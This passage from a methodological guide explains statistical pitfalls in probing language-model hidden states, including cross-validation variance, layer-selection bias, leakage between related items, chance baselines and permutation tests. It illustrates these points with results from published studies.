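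Bates and colleagues simulated 90 items with 1,000 features, only four of which affected the label. The best possible classifier would have been wrong 20% of the time. They fitted a penalised logistic regression and computed confidence intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time but missed it 31% of the time. The estimated variance was too small by a factor of about 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

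No formula can fully correct this using the results of one run. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that a single run of cross-validation cannot provide an unbiased estimate of its own variance. Bates and colleagues instead hold out one fold, cross-validate within the rest, and compare the resulting estimate with the error on the held-out fold, repeating this over many random splits. In a similar simulation, this reduced the miss rate from 28% to 13% but required about a thousand times as many model fits. They call the method nested cross-validation, though that name more often refers to a way of choosing settings.

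### How large the errors are

In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) measured the error of cross-validation for a linear SVM with C = 1, as the difference between its cross-validated accuracy and its accuracy on 10,000 new items. He drew the items from two Gaussian classes, placed so that the SVM would be about 75% accurate, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times for each sample size. The table shows the range that should contain 90% of the errors, as estimated from the spread across folds, and the range that actually contained 90% of them. Both are in percentage points either way.

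| Items | Leave-one-out: expected | Leave-one-out: actual | 50 random splits: expected | 50 random splits: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 13.8 | 18.9 | 3.4 | 15.3 |
| 100 | 7.4 | 10.3 | 2.0 | 8.1 |
| 300 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 2.1 |

Leave-one-out is cross-validation with k = n, so each test fold is a single item. In the other design, Varoquaux set aside a random 20% of the items for testing and repeated this 50 times with a new random draw. The error bars were only about a quarter as wide as they should have been, because the 50 test sets overlap heavily and the formula treats them as independent.

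Most of the error in a cross-validated accuracy estimate comes from the small number of test items. When Varoquaux replaced the SVM with the best possible classifier, which needed no training, the errors in the estimate were about as large. A better classifier or a cleverer way of splitting the data would therefore not reduce the error much.

By these figures, Bogdan's accuracy for one property at one layer could be off by four to six points. His averages over 20 properties are more precise, but less precise than averages over 20 independent measurements, because all the properties share the same 300 objects. Another of his experiments, on whether two objects are related, uses only 120 texts (60 word pairs in both orders), so a single accuracy there could be off by ten points or more. Comparisons between layers are more reliable than the accuracies themselves, because an object that is hard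 to classify tends to lower the score at every layer.

Large errors also make it easy to find a good score by trying many analyses. Varoquaux took fMRI data from a person viewing faces and places and swapped the labels in every other session, so the expected accuracy was 50%. He then ran almost 50 standard pipelines, which combined an SVM or logistic regression with different numbers of voxels and amounts of smoothing. With all 12 sessions, the scores ranged from 44% to 52%. With six sessions the highest was 57%, and with four it was 71%. The choice among pipelines does not explain all of the 71%, since the average score also shifted between subsets of sessions, perhaps because the person's attention varied.

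### Choosing k and repeating the splits

A smaller k leaves fewer items for training. With 300 items, each probe trains on 150 if k is 2, 250 if k is 6 and 270 if k is 10. A probe trained on fewer items is usually less accurate, so cross-validation tends to slightly underestimate the accuracy of a probe trained on all the items. Varoquaux, Raamana and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing and tuning brain decoders*, found this small underestimate in brain data by comparing cross-validated accuracies with accuracies on large validation sets. For classifiers with poor accuracy, however, cross-validation often gave an overestimate.

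Leave-one-out nearly removes this bias, but it requires n fits, and its errors were larger than those of repeated random splits in Varoquaux's simulations. Varoquaux and colleagues recommend leaving out 10% to 20% of the data, preferably in 10 to 50 random splits. Within that range, the exact number seems to matter little. Bates and colleagues used ten folds throughout and report that other numbers gave similar results.

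Repeating k-fold cross-validation with new random folds averages out the effect of any particular split. *Estimating misclassification error* gives 10 to 30 repetitions as the accepted practice. But repetition cannot average out the error from having drawn these 300 items rather than others, and the spread between repetitions does not indicate how large that error is.

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-4B to predict, from the last token of a programming task, whether the code the model was about to write would pass its tests. Over 50 random splits of 444 tasks, the AUC was 0.881, with a 95% interval of ±0.008. The interval appears to come from the spread across splits. If it is too narrow by the same factor as in Varoquaux's simulations, ±0.03 would be more realistic. The probe would still be far above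 chance, but a difference of 0.01 between two such probes would not be enough to show that one is better.

### Stratified folds and scores below chance

If 30 of 300 objects have a property, a fold of 50 contains five of them on average, but a random fold might contain only one or two. Stratification gives each fold the same share of positive items as the whole data set, or as close to it as the numbers permit. This ensures that every fold has positive items to test and keeps the class balance of the training sets constant.

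The balance of classes in the training set matters most in leave-one-out cross-validation. An exercise from aimacode, a collection of textbook problems in artificial intelligence, uses a data set of 100 positive and 100 negative examples and a classifier that always predicts the more common class in its training set. The classifier's leave-one-out accuracy is zero, not the 50% one would expect. Removing a positive example leaves 99 positives and 100 negatives, so the classifier wrongly predicts "negative" for the removed example. When a negative example is removed, it wrongly predicts "positive".

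An SVM can predict the larger class for every input. If the activations carry no information about the label and C is very small, the weights are close to zero, so the constant b decides every prediction. The hinge loss is lowest when b favours the larger class.

Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, trained logistic regressions on random features and random labels. The AUC should have been 0.5, but it averaged 0.23 in leave-one-out cross-validation. It was 0 with the strongest penalties and 0.48 with the weakest. A study of brain recordings, *Comparison of EEG-Features and Classification Methods for Motor Imagery*, attributes its below-chance accuracies to overfitting. The results of Austin and colleagues suggest otherwise, because the AUC was furthest below 0.5 for the most heavily penalised classifiers, which fit the training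 data least closely.

The effect also appears in real data. Austin and colleagues cut 49 public data sets down to 50 items each and found a median AUC of 0.74 with ordinary leave-one-out. The median rose to 0.81 when they also removed one random training item of the opposite class to the held-out item each time, which keeps the training balance constant. Ordinary leave-one-out also distorts the choice of penalty. In a medical data set, it favoured a much weaker penalty than the corrected version did.

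Larger folds reduce this bias but don't always remove it. *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* reports worse-than-chance curves on randomised data for pooled ten-fold cross-validation with 50 samples. The bias was large for an SVM with a curved boundary and small for a linear SVM, and stratifying the folds removed most of it. For a linear probe with six stratified folds of 50 items, the bias should be negligible.

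### Choosing the layer on the test folds

So far the researcher has fixed the layer, the token position and C in advance. But researchers often compute a cross-validated score for every layer and report the highest. Each score is a fair estimate of its own layer's accuracy, but the highest score overestimates that layer's accuracy on average, because a layer is more likely to rank first if chance raised its score.

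Suppose that none of the 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3b carries any information about a label that applies to 150 of 300 objects. Each layer's expected accuracy is 50%, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 · 0.5/300), or about 2.9 points. The highest of 28 independent values from a normal distribution lies about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean on average. The best layer would therefore score

50 + 2.0 · 2.9 = 55.8%

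or nearly 56%, with no signal at all. If the researcher also tried three token positions and five values of C at each layer, there would be 420 combinations, and the best would average about 59% if they were all independent.

Real layers are far from independent, because neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream and their probes tend to get the same items wrong. If the scores of every two layers had a correlation of ρ, the average excess would be multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.8, the best of the 28 layers would average 52.6%. The excess also shrinks if one layer is much better than the others, since chance then rarely changes which layer scores highest.

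Statisticians have long known about this bias. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, generated data with no difference between the classes, chose an SVM's settings by leave-one-out cross-validation, and found that the chosen SVM's leave-one-out error underestimated its error on new data. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* finds the same bias when only the best result from 124 variants of a classifier is reported. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, trace the problem to variance in the score used for selection. Even an unbiased score can lead to a bad choice if it is noisy, and scores are noisier on small data sets, so the selection bias is worst there.

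For language models, choosing the layer with the highest accuracy seems to inflate that accuracy only modestly. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared the peak accuracy over 12 layers with the accuracy at a layer chosen using other folds. The average difference was between 0.001 and 0.019, depending on the task.

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found a larger effect in models trained on brain recordings. Choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the peak by an average of 0.034 over 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and by 0.191 in one of them. In nine of the combinations, the intermediate layer chosen on test data seemed to beat the model's output, but the one chosen on validation data did worse than the output.

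*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) concludes that choosing probe settings did not inflate its AUCs, which measure how well the probes detect correct answers. The AUC was 0.905 for Qwen2-7B and 0.788 for GPT-2-Large when settings were chosen inside the training folds, and 0.910 and 0.761 with standard cross-validation. This comparison is weak evidence because the standard version fixed the number of dimensions at eight instead of picking the best number on the test folds. The listed search also covers only the number of dimensions, so the comparison cannot measure the effect of choosing the layer.

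This bias affects Bogdan's main results less because he plots the accuracy of every layer, but it still affects the height of any peak a reader picks out from his curves.

### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation removes the bias by making every choice within the training folds. Take 300 items, 28 layers and five values of C, which give 140 combinations:

1. Divide the items into six outer folds of 50 and set one of them aside.
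2. Divide the other 250 items into five inner folds of 50.
3. For each combination, train a probe on four inner folds and test it on the fifth. Do this five times, so that each inner fold is the test fold once, and average the five scores.
4. Choose the combination with the highest average.
5. Train a new probe with that combination on all 250 items.
6. Score this probe once on the 50 items set aside in step 1.
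7. Repeat steps 1 to 6 for the other outer folds and average the six scores.

This takes 4,206 fits, which is manageable for linear probes on stored activations. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States* uses the same scheme to choose its penalty from eight values, with five outer folds. For each outer fold, the researchers compare the penalties by training on three of the remaining folds and testing on the fourth, then refit the probe on all four.

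The result is an estimate for the whole procedure, including the choice of layer and C, rather than for any one layer, because the outer folds may lead to different choices. Di Cicco chose among eight layers and five values of C in each of 50 outer splits. Layer 30 was chosen in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in eight, and each of the other five layers was chosen at least twice. Every layer's average AUC in the inner folds was between 0.873 and 0.878, so the choice of layer hardly affected the score and was largely a matter of chance.

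The researcher trains the final probe by running steps 2 to 5 on all 300 items, and the nested score estimates how well this selection procedure works. Leave-one-out remains biased even with nesting. When Austin and colleagues used ordinary leave-one-out for the outer loop, random data still scored below chance.

### Scaling and feature selection

Any step that estimates values from the data should use only the training folds during cross-validation. In step 3, the researcher should compute the means and standard deviations for standardising from the 200 training items and apply them to the 50 test items. In step 5, the researcher computes them again from all 250 items. Di Cicco's pipeline fits both standardising and principal component analysis within the training folds. Principal component analysis replaces the entries of an activation with a smaller number of coordinates, measured along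 the directions in which the activations vary most.

Standardising on all items usually does little harm, since it does not use the labels. Selecting features by their relation to the labels is much more harmful. Suppose a researcher has 300 activations, each with 3,072 independent entries of pure noise, and assigns labels by tossing a coin. The researcher keeps the 20 entries that correlate best with the labels over all 300 items, then runs six-fold cross-validation on those 20. The measured accuracy of a difference-of-means probe would be about 75%, although its true accuracy on new items is 50%. The selection was based partly on the test items, so the same chance correlations appear in the test folds. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* explains that cross-validation cannot measure the effect of a selection step that takes place outside it. If the researcher repeated the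 selection using only the training items for each fold, the measured accuracy would return to about 50%.

### Cheaper ways to avoid the bias

*Character Information in Language Models* picks a layer without an inner cross-validation loop. It runs ordinary three-fold cross-validation at every layer and, for each test fold, picks the layer with the best average accuracy on the other two folds. The test fold can still influence the choice, because the probes scored on the other two folds were trained partly on it, but this method avoids the main error of picking a layer by its score on the test fold itself.

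With enough data, the researcher can choose the layer by cross-validation on one data set and score the probe on another. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for a model with 32 layers. It compares the layers using the difference of means, since that needs no iterative training, and keeps paired texts in the same fold. The evaluation sets are not used to choose the layer, so the scores on them are free of selection bias.

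The researcher can also fix some settings in advance. In the brain data of Varoquaux and colleagues, an SVM with C = 1 on standardised voxels was often at least as accurate as one with C chosen by nested cross-validation. Tuning helped mainly when accuracy was high because the signal was strong or there were many samples. But C = 1 may regularise too weakly for language models. In Di Cicco's study, the most frequent choice was C = 0.001, the lowest value available, so an even stronger penalty might have worked better.

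## Which items may be split between training and test

Cross-validation works only if the test items are as unrelated to the training items as new ones would be. Shuffling achieves this when the researcher collected the items independently. Bogdan's first experiment comes close to this, with one text for each object. Many probing data sets are not collected this way, because researchers tend to build many items from a few sources.

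Bogdan's experiment on whether two objects are related, for example, uses 60 word pairs, each in both orders. Shuffling these 120 texts into six folds of 20 would give a test text such as "A dog and a bone" an 84% chance (100/119) of having its reversed version in the training folds. Both versions have the same label and probably similar activations, so a probe could classify the test text correctly by recognising the pair, even if it had learned nothing about relatedness in general.

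This is a form of leakage, which is any route by which information about the test items reaches the training of the probe. Selecting features on all items is another. Related items arise in several ways:

| Relation | Example | What to keep together |
|---|---|---|
| Variants of a template | "A dog and a bone", "A bone and a dog" | All texts made from one word pair |
| Paraphrases | One question in five wordings | All wordings of the question |
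| Several positions in one text | Activations at each of ten tokens | All activations from the text |
| Matched pairs | A passage with the true date and with a false one | Both versions of the passage |
| Duplicate activations | Short answers with the same averaged activation | All copies |

A probe can score much higher when related items appear in both training and test sets. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, trained a small neural network as a probe to detect a Llama model's wrong answers to questions about people. It scored 0.904 when questions about the same person could appear in both sets, and 0.765 when they could not. Their own detector, which removes keywords from the question and measures how the answer changes, scored about the same either way. Harder test questions would have lowered the detector's score too, so the probe had probably learned to recognise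 individual people.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports a smaller effect for a linear probe that picks the best of several candidate answers. The probe's accuracy was 0.669 on a split where 195 item IDs appeared in both training and test, and 0.627 on a split with no shared IDs.

### Grouped folds

To prevent this kind of leakage, the researcher assigns every item to a group and puts each group entirely in one fold, so that no group is split between training and test. In nested cross-validation, the inner folds need the same grouping, because leakage there would distort the choice of layer and penalty.

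The researcher has to group items by whatever is supposed to be new in the test set. If the claim is about new word pairs, all items with the same pair form a group. If the claim is about words absent from the training set, any two pairs with a word in common must also be in the same group.

*Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026), a study of models that call software tools, groups its data by task, so that all steps of a task, under all experimental conditions, are in one fold. This gives 96 groups in five folds. In *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text*, Cao, Go and colleagues (2026) compared the writing of 412 people with model-written texts matched to each person, and grouped the data by author. Their classifier uses text statistics rather than activations, but the same rule applies.

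Sometimes related items form chains that link almost the whole data set. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the catalogue numbers of hacking techniques and software weaknesses, and trained a probe to detect answers containing numbers that do not exist. Their main analysis kept the six answers to each prompt in one fold. They also wanted to test the probe on catalogue numbers absent from its training data, which meant grouping any two answers that shared a prompt or a number. One answer shared a number with a second, which shared a different number with a third, and so on, until a single group contained 8,595 of the 8,664 answers. They had decided in advance to report no score if the largest group exceeded 20% of the data, so they did not report one for this test.

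As an alternative, they divided the catalogue numbers into five fixed blocks and tested on one block at a time. The probe's AUC was 0.832, compared with 0.944 in the main analysis. The two values are not strictly comparable, because this version also redefined the labels and activations to cover only the numbers in the test block. Still, a classifier that received only the catalogue numbers had an AUC of 0.983 in the main analysis, so much of the probe's 0.944 could come from recognising individual numbers.

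Discarding some of the data can also break such chains. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, used 1.46 million judgements in which people saw images of three objects and chose the odd one out. There were only 1,854 objects, so each appeared in many triplets. They assigned two thirds of the objects to training and one third to testing, and discarded every triplet that mixed the two. This leaves (2/3)³ = 8/27 of the triplets for training, or about 433,000, and (1/3)³ = 1/27 for testing, or about 54,000. Two thirds of the judgements are lost. If each item had two objects instead of three, the loss would be 4/9.

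Grouping also shows how much independent data there is. Li and colleagues' 8,664 answers come from 1,508 prompts, and a data set with ten tokens from each of 300 texts has 3,000 rows but only 300 independent texts.

### Matched pairs and accuracy below chance

Leakage lowers the score when related items have opposite labels. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained logistic regressions to detect when a passage contradicts what Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned in training. The probes' training data contain each example twice, once with a passage that supports the correct answer and once with that answer replaced by a different name or term of the same type, so that the passage conflicts with what the model learned. This gave 852 activations, all taken at the last token of the prompt.

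When Yen shuffled the individual rows, the probe's accuracy on held-out rows at layer 8 was 0.244, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Accuracy was 0.56 when both versions of each example stayed on the same side of the split.

The shuffled split does worse because the test row is nearly a copy of a training row with the opposite label. Let h be the activation of the training version and h′ that of the test version. Their scores are related by

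s(h′) = s(h) − w·(h − h′)

Suppose the training version has the label "conflict". With thousands of dimensions and fewer than 852 training items, the probe can fit the training labels, so s(h) will be clearly positive, say 1. The test version should get a negative score, which requires w·(h − h′) to be greater than 1. But the prompts differ in only a few words, so their activations at the last token may be almost the same in an early layer. If w·(h − h′) is 0.3, the test version scores 0.7 and the probe wrongly predicts "conflict".

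If both versions had been in the training set, the probe would have had to find a direction that separates them. With only one there, the probe can fit its label using the wording of the question, which both versions share. In a random split with 20% of the rows for testing, about 80% of the test rows have their other version in the training set. If the probe got all of those wrong and half of the rest right, its accuracy would be 0.10. Yen's 0.244 is between that and chance.

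The damage depends on how strongly a layer separates the two versions. If w·(h − h′) is 2, the test version scores −1 and the probe is right despite the leakage. A leaky split can therefore exaggerate the differences between layers, and Yen advises against using it to choose one. In this case it did little harm to the choice: the leaky split selected layer 20, where accuracy was also high, at 0.88, with the examples kept together. (Even with the corrected split, random directions often did about as well as Yen's probe on the texts it was meant for.)

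Some data sets contain both kinds of relation. Each of Bogdan's 50 analogies comes in four valid orders, such as "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" and the same analogy with its halves exchanged. He made invalid versions by swapping words. With a random split, training on an analogy's other valid orders would push the score of a valid test text in the right direction, while training on its invalid versions would push it in the wrong direction. The two effects could partly cancel, so an unremarkable accuracy does not rule out leakage.

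### Identical activations in both folds

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) found leakage in a control experiment. Zolfaghari made two copies of each of five models and fine-tuned one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. A logistic regression then classified averaged activations by which copy had produced them. Its best AUC was at least 0.9997 for every model.

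Any fine-tuning changes a model's activations, so the probe might have detected the training process rather than something related to wrong answers. As a control, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies on random subsets of data that did not differ in correctness, and trained a probe to tell these copies apart. This probe was expected to fail, but its AUC was also close to 1.

Zolfaghari then compared the activations pair by pair and found some that were bit-for-bit identical. Averaging over tokens can produce such duplicates when responses are short or follow a template. Ordinary stratified folds had put copies of the same vector in both the training and test data, so the probe could label a test item by matching it to its copy. This raises the score if the copies have the same label. If the two fine-tuned models produce the same vector, the copies have opposite labels and the score falls,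 as in Yen's data.

Putting all copies of a vector in the same fold removed this leakage. The control's AUC still stayed between 0.99 and 1.00 from the first layer onwards in all five models, so leakage was not needed to explain the high score. Two models fine-tuned on different random data are easy to tell apart from their activations, so it was wrong to assume that the control was uninformative.

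### Measuring the effect of leakage

Related items can be present without affecting a score. The simplest check is to run both ordinary and grouped folds and compare the results.

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) did this with two- to four-step arithmetic problems. A program generated 500 problems from 12 templates. For each problem, it produced a correct solution and up to three versions with a wrong intermediate result, for a total of 1,400 solutions. The probe had to detect from the activations whether the solution so far contained an error. Ordinary stratified folds could put solutions to the same problem in both training and test, while the grouped folds kept them together.

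| Model | Ordinary folds (AUC) | Grouped folds (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.995 | 0.992 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.991 | 0.994 |
| Qwen3-4B with extended reasoning | 0.991 | 0.994 |

The differences are at most 0.003, no larger than the typical variation between folds. The formula for matched pairs predicts such small differences when a layer separates the correct and corrupted versions by a wide margin. The comparison does not exclude every kind of leakage, because Goel and colleagues grouped by problem. With about 42 problems per template, the training data still contained dozens of problems from the same template as each test problem. Grouping by template would have been a stricter test.

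For texts without a known common source, the researcher can search for near-duplicates. *Gate AI* (2026), a security benchmark for language models, compares the sets of five-character strings in two texts and puts the texts in the same group if at least 80% of the strings found in either occur in both. Pieces cut from the same longer prompt also go into one group. The difference between the scores with ordinary and grouped folds is then an estimate of leakage.

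Both sets of folds should be stratified. An earlier version of *Gate AI* used grouped folds without stratification, so part of the difference came from folds with unequal shares of positive items. The check also depends on how well the texts are grouped. If the search finds no near-duplicates, every text forms its own group and the grouped folds are the same as ordinary ones.

### Random folds and held-out categories

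Even without leakage, the choice of folds determines what a score means. Random folds usually test the probe on the same kinds of items it was trained on. In Bogdan's first experiment, the probe for "edible" may be tested on a pear after training on an apple, a plum and a cherry. It could score well by learning separate activation patterns for fruit, vegetables and bread, without finding anything that all edible objects share.

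To test for a signal shared across categories, the researcher can hold out a whole category, for example by training on every object except fruit and testing on fruit. If all the fruit is edible, the test fold also needs inedible objects, preferably from another category left out of training, such as tools. A low score would mean that the probe's direction does not extend to fruit, though a probe trained on fruit might still find the information easily in the same layer.

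Two such tests gave very different results in Zolfaghari's data. Keeping all answers to the same question in one fold lowered the AUC by at most 0.0192, so the probe worked on other questions from the same benchmark. Zolfaghari then reworded 106 held-out questions by replacing words, changing the sentence structure, or translating them into another language and back. The AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. Part of this drop may be due to training settings, which may have differed between the fine-tuned models in the rewording test and those in the main experiment.

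### Herbivores and carnivores

Bogdan's test of whether an animal would eat a food holds out one category of animal at a time. One fold contains the herbivores and the other the carnivores, and both folds include plants and meat as foods. He trained the SVM on one fold and tested it on the other, then did the reverse.

A probe that reads only the type of food must fail this test. Suppose that one entry of the activation, f, is +1 for plants and −1 for meat. The rule "plant means yes" is always right for the herbivores in the training fold, so the trained probe has the score s = f. This rule is always wrong for the carnivores in the test fold, so the test accuracy is 0%. The probe cannot learn a weight for the type of animal, because that type is constant in the training fold. With random folds, f would be unrelated to the label and the accuracy would be about 50%.

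To succeed, the probe needs a signal that has the same meaning for both kinds of animal. Let a second entry, m, be +g if the animal eats the food and −g if it does not. Among herbivores, f and m always have the same sign, so the training data cannot show which of them matters. The hard-margin SVM gives weight to each in proportion to its size:

w = (1, g) / (1 + g²)

| Text | Fold | Eats it? | Score if g = 0.5 | Score if g = 2 |
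|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leaf and a deer | training | yes | 1 | 1 |
| A steak and a deer | training | no | −1 | −1 |
| A leaf and a lion | test | no | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| A steak and a lion | test | yes | −0.6 | 0.6 |

The probe fits the training fold perfectly whether g is 0.5 or 2, but it gets every carnivore wrong at 0.5 and every carnivore right at 2. The change occurs at g = 1, where the two signals are equally strong. A probe can therefore score 0% on a layer that contains a perfectly reliable signal for "eats it", if the signal for the type of food is stronger.

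Bogdan's accuracy was above chance, which is better evidence of a common signal than the same accuracy with random folds would be. But a layer can also score higher on this test because its food signal is weaker. Accuracy here peaks at a deeper layer than accuracy for properties of single objects, perhaps partly because the type of food becomes less prominent with depth.

The common signal may not concern eating either. Deer and leaves often occur in the same texts, as do lions and meat, so m might only reflect that two words are related. The results of Bogdan's separate experiment on relatedness peak at a similar depth, which fits this explanation. Adding plants that people associate with a carnivore but that it does not eat, such as the grass in which a lion hides, could help distinguish eating from relatedness, because a probe for relatedness would tend to output "yes" for them.

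### Held-out types of error

Goel and colleagues also held out categories of wrong intermediate results. The five categories were the correct value plus one, the result of a wrong operation such as adding instead of multiplying, a value in the wrong unit, ten times the correct value, and a percentage subtracted from 100. For each model, they trained the probe on four categories and tested it on the fifth, holding out each category in turn.

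The AUC was above 0.91 in all 25 cases, and the averages for the five models were between 0.968 and 0.996. Wrong units and values ten times too large gave perfect separation. A probe that had learned only the typical appearance of each error, such as an extra zero, should have done much worse on a type absent from its training data. The most informative error is adding one to the correct value, because the result looks almost the same.

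The result is slightly less secure than it looks from the numbers. Goel and colleagues pooled the correct solutions across all five tests, so they seem to have trained and tested on the same ones, which would raise the AUC. They also note that digits, length and size still differ between correct and corrupted solutions. A surface feature common to all five types, such as less typical numbers, would carry over to a held-out type just as well as a general signal that the result is wrong.

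The same probe could not predict whether an error would make the final answer wrong. For problems that the model solved correctly without the inserted error, the probe's AUC for this prediction was between 0.47 and 0.53.

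## Chance level, significance and statistical power

A probe with an AUC between 0.47 and 0.53, like the one Goel and colleagues trained to predict wrong final answers, performs about as well as chance. Accuracy is harder to judge because its chance level depends on how common each class is and how often the probe predicts it. A score slightly above chance may be luck, and a probe may score at chance only because the researcher tested too few items.

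### The majority baseline

The accuracy of always predicting the larger class is called the majority baseline. It is 80% in the earlier example with 60 edible objects out of 300. A probe that instead answers "edible" at random for a share q of the objects has an expected accuracy of

0.2q + 0.8(1 − q) = 0.8 − 0.6q

or 68% if q is 0.2 and 50% if q is 0.5. An uninformative probe can therefore have an expected accuracy anywhere between 20% and 80%. An informative probe, on the other hand, can fall below the majority baseline. If it gets 45 of the 60 edible objects and 180 of the 240 others right, its accuracy is 225/300, or 75%. That is five points worse than always answering "not edible", although the probe is right about three quarters of each class.

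Bogdan reports plain accuracy averaged over 20 properties. The baseline for this figure is the mean of the 20 majority shares. Most of the properties probably apply to fewer than half of the objects, so 50% is probably too low a baseline. If ten properties applied to 20% of the objects and ten to 40%, for example, the baseline would be 70%. In *I have been poking around with LLMs, and I found some results*, the LessWrong version of the work, he describes several accuracies as above chance but does not give a chance level or a significance test.

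Balanced accuracy and AUC solve this problem when the researcher scores the probe, because their chance levels do not depend on the class sizes.

Class weights change how the SVM is trained. An ordinary SVM applies the same penalty C to margin violations in both classes. If the activations separate the classes poorly, the SVM can lower its total loss by shifting the constant b towards the larger class, and it then rarely predicts the smaller one. To prevent this, the researcher multiplies C for each class by n / (2 × the size of that class), where n is the total number of objects. With 60 edible objects and 240 others, the factor is 2.5 for the edible objects and 0.625 for the rest, so a violation by an edible object is penalized four times as heavily and both classes have the same total weight. Class weights often raise balanced accuracy and lower plain accuracy. The AUC usually changes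 little, because most of the effect is on the threshold.

None of these remedies makes up for the small number of positive items. If a probe guesses at random, its balanced accuracy has a standard deviation of 2.9 points with 150 positive and 150 negative items, 3.6 points with 60 and 240, and 4.8 points with 30 and 270.

### Thresholds from a formula

When a classifier guesses between two equally common classes, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. Mari, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning and EEG can classify passive viewing of discrete categories*, use this distribution to set a significance threshold. With 200 items, accuracy must exceed 56% to be significant at the 0.05 level, 58% at the 0.01 level and 61% at the 0.001 level. With 300 items, the threshold at the 0.05 level is just under 55%.

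For c classes, the success rate in the formula is 1/c instead of ½, which is only appropriate if the classes are the same size. If 60 of 300 objects are edible, an uninformative probe that always predicts "inedible" is right 80% of the time. Using 0.8 in the formula raises the threshold to about 84%.

*Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images* recommends the binomial method because it gives results comparable to those of a permutation test and needs much less computation. But Hebart and colleagues warn that cross-validated accuracies do not follow a binomial distribution. Schreiber and Krekelberg (2013), in *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging*, show how large the resulting error can be.

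Schreiber and Krekelberg simulated brain recordings in which 512 voxels contained only noise, and cross-validated a linear SVM on two conditions with 15 blocks each. They tested each block ten times, each time with a different block from the other condition. The average accuracy was 50%, as expected for noise. But when they treated the results as 150 independent tests, 16% of the noise data sets were significant at the 0.05 level in a binomial test. The tests were not independent, because the same blocks appeared repeatedly and the training sets overlapped. A t-test on the accuracies of the separate folds also gave too many false positives, even when each block was tested only once.

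Much of this disagreement comes from applying the formula to different kinds of scores. Mari and colleagues applied the threshold to recordings that their classifier had not trained on. In that case, the same classifier is used for every test item, so the binomial distribution is a reasonable approximation if the items are independent. Hebart and colleagues likewise accept the binomial test when no data are reused. A researcher can therefore use the formula for a separate test set, but not for a cross-validated score.

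A similar formula exists for the AUC. Hai and Li use the standard result that, if the scores are unrelated to the labels, the AUC of a fixed probe on held-out items has a variance of

(n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 · n₊ · n₋)

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative items. To see whether this also works for cross-validation, they ran their whole pipeline on pure noise. The standard deviation of the cross-validated AUC was 1.17 to 1.31 times the formula's value, and tests at the 0.05 level gave false positives in 7% to 11% of cases. Treating five repetitions of the cross-validation as independent raised this to between 22% and 32%. Hai and Li therefore multiply the formula's standard deviation by 1.4, which reduced the false positives to between 2% and 4%.

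The table applies both versions to 300 items. The last two columns give the AUC that a probe must exceed at the 0.05 level.

| Positive / negative items | Standard deviation of the AUC | Threshold, held-out items | Threshold, cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 / 150 | 0.033 | 0.555 | 0.577 |
| 60 / 240 | 0.042 | 0.569 | 0.596 |
| 30 / 270 | 0.056 | 0.592 | 0.628 |

The factor of 1.4 comes from one pipeline, and another could need a different one.

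### The permutation test

A permutation test estimates the chance distribution from the researcher's own data and pipeline:

1. Run the whole procedure with the true labels and record the score.
2. Shuffle the labels among the items and leave the activations as they are. The class sizes stay the same, but any relation between labels and activations is lost.
3. Repeat the whole procedure with the shuffled labels and record the score.
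4. Do steps 2 and 3 B times, for example 1,000 times.
5. Count the exceedances, which are the shuffled scores at least as high as the true one, and compute

p = (1 + exceedances) / (B + 1)

If 12 of 1,000 shuffled scores reach the true score, p is 13/1,001, or 0.013.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the formula adds 1. If the activations carry no information about the labels, the true score is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores. It ranks first with probability 1/(B + 1), so p should never be smaller than that. Dividing the number of exceedances by B gives zero when the true score ranks first. The error is small for a single test, but Bogdan's first experiment has 1,680 combinations of property, layer and kind of activation. With 1,000 shuffles for each, an average of 1.7 combinations would have a p-value of exactly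 zero even if no layer carried any information. A correction for multiple tests multiplies the p-values, so a p-value of zero stays significant however many tests there are. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows that counting the original order of the labels as one of the shuffles leads to the same formula.

Step 3 has to include every part of the procedure that uses the labels, such as feature selection and the choice of C or of the layer. In the earlier example, picking 20 entries of pure noise using all 300 items gave a measured accuracy of about 75%. If the researcher shuffled the labels only after picking the entries, the shuffled scores would average 50% and the 75% would look highly significant. Picking new entries after each shuffle would raise the shuffled scores to about 75% as well, so the measured accuracy would correctly not be significant. A permutation test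 corrects only the p-value, so the measured accuracy would still be 25 points too high.

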